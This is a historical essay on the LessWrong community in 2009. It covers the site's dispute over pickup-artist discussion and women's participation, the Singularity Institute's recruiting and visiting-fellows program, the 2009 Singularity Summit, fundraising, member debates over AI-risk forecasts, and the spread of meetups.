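The best evidence for Alicorn's complaint came from women who had until then read the site without commenting. One, a 21-year-old, wrote that she and her friends found much of the site's conversation about women off-putting. She said that talk of "getting" attractive women put her in the same category as "a fancy car or a big house", and that she felt humiliated when she read it.

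One commenter disagreed, arguing that LessWrong was far less sexist than society at large and that women made up a larger share of commenters on "Roissy in DC", a blog by an openly misogynistic pickup artist, than on LessWrong. He thought few people of either sex cared about Newcomb's problem or strong AI, and those who did happened to be mostly men. A woman who was reading up on AI told him that he was being careless about women's interests, but she also doubted that sexism kept women away. Another woman had no sympathy for people who got upset about such things.

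The comparison with Roissy is weak, because people went there to talk about dating and might put up with a lot to do so. A woman who came to LessWrong for decision theory had less reason to put up with it. Still, the women in the thread hadn't left, so their comments can't show how many others had.

Some members attacked the idea of objectification. One wrote that if it means not respecting a person's goals and interests, he objectified his bus driver every day and saw nothing wrong with it. Alicorn answered that by respect she meant recognizing that other people's goals are comparable to your own, which doesn't require approving of them. Another commenter proposed dropping the word "objectification" and talking about disregard for what the other person wants. He called this disregard "unFriendly", after the term Friendly AI, because nobody would want a powerful AI to treat humans that way.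 His version is clearer than Alicorn's original definition, and it explains why a man can have an excellent model of a woman's mind and still treat her badly.

Opponents of a ban thought the site was about to give up one of its strengths. One reader valued LessWrong for discussing politically incorrect questions honestly, and expected race, religion and differences in IQ to be banned next. He wrote that part of the rationality community "just died". In another thread, Alicorn had suggested a moratorium on pickup because she doubted that a less clear-cut policy would work. But Yudkowsky's policy left the decision to voters, and a member who supported it pointed out that writers who want an audience have to care how readers react.

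One commenter took the claim to scientific honesty seriously and made a more damaging reply. Evolutionary psychology is supposed to explain what people have in common across cultures, the commenter argued, but the site's pickup theorists had considered only modern Western women. They hadn't looked for cultures that contradicted their theories, and some had hinted that anyone who offered a cultural explanation was avoiding hard facts. This was a good reason to criticize the theories, but not to stop discussing them.

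The objection that the standard was too vague had more force. Robin Hanson argued that few people have overwhelming hard data about gender, so requiring it would in effect silence the topic. Another commenter replied that LessWrong already held political claims to a higher standard, and that the long history of confident error about women justified doing the same here. Someone else reduced the whole policy to a few habits:

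- use "they" or pick pronouns at random
- take care when addressing the reader as "you"
- question generalizations that lack strong peer-reviewed support.

These were fairly easy to follow, but Yudkowsky's test was harder to apply. He told members to forget what counted as sexist and report what made them personally want to flee. A commenter promptly answered that having to monitor his writing in case it scared someone away made *him* want to flee, and the test offered no way to choose between him and the 21-year-old.

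HughRistik objected that Alicorn had described the site unfairly. He agreed with most of her requests, but he had written several posts and comments that criticized pickup as well as defending it, and she had mentioned none of them. When a pickup artist called Sirducer posted remarks that she found offensive, P. J. Eby, who himself thought some pickup ideas were useful, told Sirducer that the problem was his own sense of entitlement, not the women. HughRistik asked why "a dogpile of critical comments" wasn't enough. Alicorn replied that she counted three people, that one was hard to place on any side, and that at least one, herself, didn't want the job. Both were partly right, since careful discussion of pickup did exist, but by HughRistik's own account it got some upvotes and no long threads, while polarizing discussion got the attention.

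### October and afterwards

The subject came up again within three months. In early October MBlume opened a thread for women on the site, titled "oy, girls on lw, want to get together some time?", which drew about 185 comments. That month Alicorn also wrote "The First Step is to Admit That You Have a Problem", which was not about pickup. It distinguished a problem, a state of affairs you don't like, from a task, something you can do to reach a state you prefer.

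In "Let them eat cake", HughRistik used Alicorn's distinction between problems and tasks to argue that ordinary dating advice treats a problem as a task. Telling a lonely man to find a girlfriend doesn't help if he doesn't know how. This was the old case for pickup restated in Alicorn's terms. The post drew 575 comments, about twice as many as October's quotation thread, so any agreement to drop the subject hadn't lasted.

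In April Salamon had wanted to bring in interpersonal skills partly because more women might already have them. In December, in a comment under the Singularity Institute's call for visiting fellows, she named the pickup community, which Alicorn had wanted members to stop admiring, as one place to learn social skills.

Members kept returning to the dispute. A September 2010 post was titled "More art, less stink: Taking the PU out of PUA", and in February 2011 someone proposed a post on attraction and seduction for heterosexual male rationalists. In a later thread, a commenter called LessWrong "infamous" for its gender drama. A woman who had long read the site without an account came across *Sayeth the Girl* years afterwards and registered because of it. She was encouraged that some members cared but discouraged that others didn't. In May 2026, a commenter on a post called "Some Dating Stories"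 linked to *Of Exclusionary Speech and Gender Politics*.

When Alexander ran his survey again in 2011, 1,090 people answered, 89 percent of them men and 8.4 percent women. The share of women had nearly tripled since 2009, and their number had risen from five to 92. Members were still arguing about pickup in those years, so the talk hadn't stopped women from joining, though more might have joined without it. The 2009 share is also uncertain, since three more women among the respondents would have raised it to almost 5 percent. Later surveys ranged from 61 responses in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016, according to *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024), which also reports that responses to the 2023 survey came in bursts as different places advertised it. Changes in the share of women between surveys may therefore partly reflect who saw the link.

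## The Singularity Institute, the meetups and the continued focus on AI risk

In February 2009 Yudkowsky decided that Overcoming Bias had spent too much of the winter on the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to overtake human intelligence, and he announced a two-month break from the subject. When LessWrong opened, its About page extended the break, asking members not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until the end of April, to prevent "topic drift". According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, members called these subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes called Yudkowsky's employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

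The limit was awkward for people who had come from Overcoming Bias to argue about AI. When one member listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky on the subject, another told him to wait until May. Someone suggested a sister site for AI, and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute was open to the idea. Another member wanted topic flags so that readers tired of Friendly AI or libertarian politics could hide them.

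But the Institute was already recruiting before the limit expired. Salamon posted a call for skilled volunteers and potential interns in April. On 27 April, in the essay that ended his daily posts, Yudkowsky admitted to "ulterior motives". He hoped that people who met his ideas about rationality through some other cause would read further and eventually give the Institute their professional skills. He said he had served rationality honestly as a cause in its own right and wouldn't insist on recruiting everyone he taught. Still, he had gambled 21 months of writing on his own cause getting help from it. One reader who had meant only to say thank you donated $30 instead.

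### How many posts were about AI?

From May, members could write freely about AI, but most wrote about other things. Of the 308 titles that the LessWrong Wiki lists for July to December, about 12 concern AI or the Singularity, and four of those are notices about the Institute's conference, fellowships and fundraising. Another five, including "How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?", concern other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Together, these 17 posts make up 5.5 percent of the list.

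Counting by title misses a fair number of relevant posts, including Wei Dai's August post on decision theory, which he framed as a design for an AI, and a November post on forecasting that attacked belief in the Singularity. Including such posts might double the share, but roughly nine posts in ten would still be about something else. Discussion of the subject continued largely through the Institute's activities and a few long comment threads.

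### From the site to the house in Santa Clara

In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong members gathered in a house in Santa Clara, California, to work with the Institute on reducing existential risk. Henrik Jonsson, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of his vacation there, though he had worried that he wasn't talented enough. He worked on the website for the Institute's conference, on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, and on The Uncertain Future, a web tool that calculates what a user's probabilities for various events imply. By December he was back in the house and seemed to have found a programming job nearby, which would let him donate and join more projects.

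In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, posted on 1 December, Salamon (2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. The Institute would pay for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but offered no stipend. Fellows might write academic papers on AI risk, make popular videos, or work on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". They could also improve the LessWrong wiki or write good posts for the site.

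Salamon wanted applicants who were capable, serious about rationality and passionate about reducing existential risk. Her long list of optional extras included a legal background, management experience and being unlike the typical LessWrong member. She wrote that timidity about applying "destroys the world, by failing to save it", and that she knew of more than one brilliant person who had doubted their own ability and never got in touch.

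Nineteen people emailed Salamon within two days, and the post drew 272 comments. An 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school wrote that it was only now sinking in that people at the Institute were actually working on these problems, and asked which skills would be useful in a few years. Salamon suggested practising weighing evidence fairly, learning mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, working on people skills, and exercising. She also warned that someone who reasons as badly as most people do can make things worse by acting on big abstract conclusions.

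Several commenters traced their own timidity to a document Yudkowsky had written around 2002 for would-be AI programmers. He had suggested that the best programmers in the world might not be good enough, and then that the project would probably use Java, a common commercial language. This led to a long argument about Java. Yudkowsky explained that he had mainly wanted to avoid C++, and that he no longer thought of AI as a coding problem.

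The more important complaint was that the document made it sound as if the Institute could use only donors and elite programmers. Yudkowsky agreed that it needed updating and said its standard applied only to the final programming team. He added that Salamon could work with a much wider range of people than he could. The thread provides some support for this, since one commenter whom the document had discouraged applied that day.

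In March 2010 the Institute also invited Dai to a small workshop on decision theory. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai told the members of a mailing list he had founded years earlier that many people at the Institute had been following the list all along. The executive director wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that LessWrong and the Institute's conference were part of 12 years of "movement-building", which had been needed to create a community of support and a pool of potential researchers.

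### The Summit in New York

The conference was the Singularity Summit, held in New York on 3 and 4 October. In *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, Yudkowsky (2009) highlighted three speakers for rationalists: Robin Hanson, Gary Drescher and the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers is known for his arguments about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. When a commenter joked about this, Yudkowsky replied that Chalmers was probably one of the greatest philosophers of the time, "even if he is insane". He considered someone who gets nine steps of an argument right and goes mad on the tenth much more interesting to read than someone who goes wrong on the second.

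In the same thread, readers argued briefly about what the Summit was for. Several wanted a live webcast. Aleksei Riikonen thought this was a luxury for insiders, and that the organizers should concentrate on impressing newcomers such as mainstream chief executives, who might not enjoy being filmed. Kaj Sotala answered that people put more into a community they feel attached to, and that watching and chatting together online would help create that attachment.

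More than 800 people attended the 2009 Singularity Summit, where a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Myers (2009) in the *Forbes* report *Machine Intelligence*. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, counted over 30 talks and panels. Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks. Salamon gave one of her talks on the intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in ability that might follow once an AI can improve itself. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, had talked to her before and wasn't surprised to hear that such an AI would come fast if it came at all and would be beyond human comprehension. He thought she had rushed the end of her talk.

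The audience heard about more than risk. As Myers told it, the crowd loved Brad Templeton's videos of robotic cars and applauded wildly for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, was gloomier, saying that humans after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are now. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the subject vital to long-term investing. Myers also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a computer science PhD student at Berkeley who hadn't attended, as saying that AI comparable to humans was nowhere close and that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned the Singularity. One graduate student may not represent the whole field, but members of LessWrong worried about the same thing.

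### Money

At the end of December Yudkowsky reminded readers of the Institute's challenge grant, under which donors had promised to match all contributions up to $100,000 until 28 February 2010. One commenter liked being able to pick a specific project, because he cared most about reducing suffering and didn't quite share the staff's values. But he pointed out that several projects on the Institute's list had received about $5 of the thousands they needed, and that seeing this would not encourage other donors.

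In the last days of the appeal the fund was $11,840 short, and members began announcing their donations in a LessWrong thread. One was giving 22.5 percent of gross income that year. A student had cut back on personal spending to give $500 towards a paper on "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion so fast that people would have little time to react. Others gave $10. Members also argued about the economist Steven Landsburg's advice, which Yudkowsky accepted, that a small donor should give everything to the single best charity. The fund reached its target, though it isn't clear how much of the money came from LessWrong.

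### An article for academics

The Institute's arguments were hard for outsiders to assess because Yudkowsky had spread them across hundreds of blog posts. Hanson had criticized him for not writing them up in standard academic form. On 17 November, Sotala (2009) proposed in *A Less Wrong singularity article* that members do it for him. The journal *Minds and Machines* was planning a special issue on transhumanism, cognitive enhancement and AI, with papers of 4,000 to 12,000 words due in January. Sotala set up a draft on the wiki for anyone to edit.

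Sotala had planned to spend the second half of the joint paper on Friendly AI. Shulman told him the Institute was already preparing a paper on machine ethics for the same issue, so Sotala narrowed the joint paper to "FOOM", the site's slang for an AI improving itself very fast.

The proposal drew 215 comments. One commenter, who had reviewed models of the Singularity for a paper, thought the article was badly needed because many of the ideas existed only as folklore. With no source cited, the ideas looked like the commenter's own, and insiders might think the commenter was stealing credit. Others doubted that the plan would work. One invoked the bystander effect, people's tendency not to act when they assume someone else will, and said that letting anyone edit the draft was the same as killing it. The same commenter had looked through back issues and found that almost every paper had a single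 author. Another objection was that critics might refuse to spend time on a paper Yudkowsky hadn't endorsed, since his supporters could say that the real arguments were elsewhere. One member asked why others should think the article worth their time if Yudkowsky didn't think it worth his.

Four days after the proposal, Zack M. Davis asked on the wiki whether the idea was bad or the writing on the page was just lame. The main weakness was the one raised in the comment about bystanders. Readers in a comment thread had been good at finding mistakes in Dai's decision problems, where each could contribute by checking one step, but a journal article needed somebody to take responsibility for all of it.

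Members could also ask Yudkowsky questions directly. A member, MichaelGR, proposed a question-and-answer session on 29 October and opened a thread for questions in November. In August Yudkowsky had discussed AI in a recorded conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his blog post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologized in case the two had agreed too much. The first commenter thought Yudkowsky seemed very confident for someone discussing things nobody had ever seen.

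### Objections from members

On 25 November, taw, one of the site's most frequent authors, made the most direct attack on belief in the Singularity in "Contrarianism and reference class forecasting". taw recommended the outside view, in which you predict how something will turn out from how similar things have turned out before and ignore the details of the case. taw argued that none of the many things said to offer eternal or very long life had worked, and so saw no reason to believe in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. taw likewise treated the Singularity as one more belief in the coming of a new world. taw thought that even a fairly bad outside view was more reliable than the best inside view anyone could realistically expect, in which you argue from the details.

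Yudkowsky replied in full the following year in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experiments behind the method, which showed that students predict more accurately when they will finish their work if they consider only when they finished last time. But he doubted that these results justified choosing a class of similar cases for every difficult question and then refusing to hear arguments about specifics.

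Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. A student's next assignment closely resembles the last one, but nobody knows which past events AI resembles, and the forecast depends almost entirely on which ones are chosen. If AI is grouped with new technologies instead of prophecies, the success rate is no longer zero. taw's argument still gave believers some reason to explain why their detailed reasoning was better than the reasoning behind earlier failed predictions. This was hard to do in 2009 because nobody could test the designs in question.

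Other members questioned the speed of self-improvement. Phil Goetz used information theory to examine it in an October post that drew 95 comments. A sceptic in Sotala's thread said he would take FOOM seriously if someone showed that intelligence was a quantity you could reason about like the neutrons in a nuclear reactor. It seemed to him much harder to define than that, since an agent can lose its power over an opponent as soon as the opponent learns its source code and can simulate it. This is a good objection to loose talk of chain reactions, but an AI could still become dangerous even if no single number measured its intelligence.

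On 10 October, Mitchell Porter posted "How to get that Friendly Singularity: a minority view", which drew 69 comments. He accepted the goal of a Friendly AI but not the usual route to it, and his disagreement was about the nature of consciousness. Within days he followed the post with "How to think like a quantum monadologist".

By December, members were also arguing about whether the Institute was working sensibly. Under *A question of rationality*, mormon2's attack on Yudkowsky, one commenter suggested that an organization serious about building Friendly AI should recruit from Google, Intel, IBM and the US military's research agency, DARPA, instead of from LessWrong. Yudkowsky answered that these places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small group of young stars, such as winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, and some experienced ones. The professional skills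 he needed didn't exist yet, so he looked for talent and the ability to learn quickly.

That answered the question about recruitment, but made it hard for an outsider to judge whether the Institute was making progress. One commenter complained that members were dismissing a valid question because the person asking it was unpopular with the "inner circle". The commenter disagreed with some of mormon2's points, but thought outsiders who saw this would conclude the Institute couldn't answer tough questions, and fewer of them would join.

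### Meetups

Overcoming Bias readers were already meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2008, before LessWrong existed. In August 2009, Salamon recalled that the meetup at the October 2008 Summit had been the largest of the Bay Area's frequent meetups. In London, taw organized a first meeting in April 2009, and others followed in May and June. The first meeting introduced some members to "paranoid debating", a game in which a group tries to agree on an estimate while one player secretly tries to mislead it.

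During the second half of the year the meetings spread:

| Date | Place | Who announced it | Link to the Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 July | Bay Area | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Vassar billed, with Hanson |
| 3–4 October | New York, at the Summit | Salamon | Staff and associates |
| From October | New York, regular | MBlume | Local |
| 11 October | Boston | Carl Shulman | Shulman worked with the Institute |
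| 12 October | New Haven | Carl Shulman | Same |
| 18 October | Waterloo, Ontario | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| 28 November | Auckland | AndrewH | Local |
| 16 December | Philadelphia | Peter de Blanc | No staff billed |

The Summit probably contributed to the cluster in October. The Boston and New Haven meetups took place about a week after it. Salamon had urged people on the East Coast to come to the Summit because she wanted to meet them, and she offered to help anyone short of money find a shared hotel room or a ride. She thought people who had never been to a large gathering of rationalists should see the community "face to face" and work out whom to stay in touch with.

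MBlume set up a shared calendar on 7 October, and on 30 October Vassar, the Institute's president, posted a list of local groups. The list helped readers find meetings that his staff didn't run. London and Auckland were too far from California for staff to visit often, so the groups there depended on local members.

Attendance is mostly unknown. The notice for Waterloo drew 17 comments, Boston's 12, New Haven's nine and Philadelphia's two, but people may have attended without commenting, or commented to say they couldn't come. The year's last meetup notice, from Marcello, was for "Positive-affect-day-Schelling-point-mas", meaning Merry Christmas. A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without having to discuss it.
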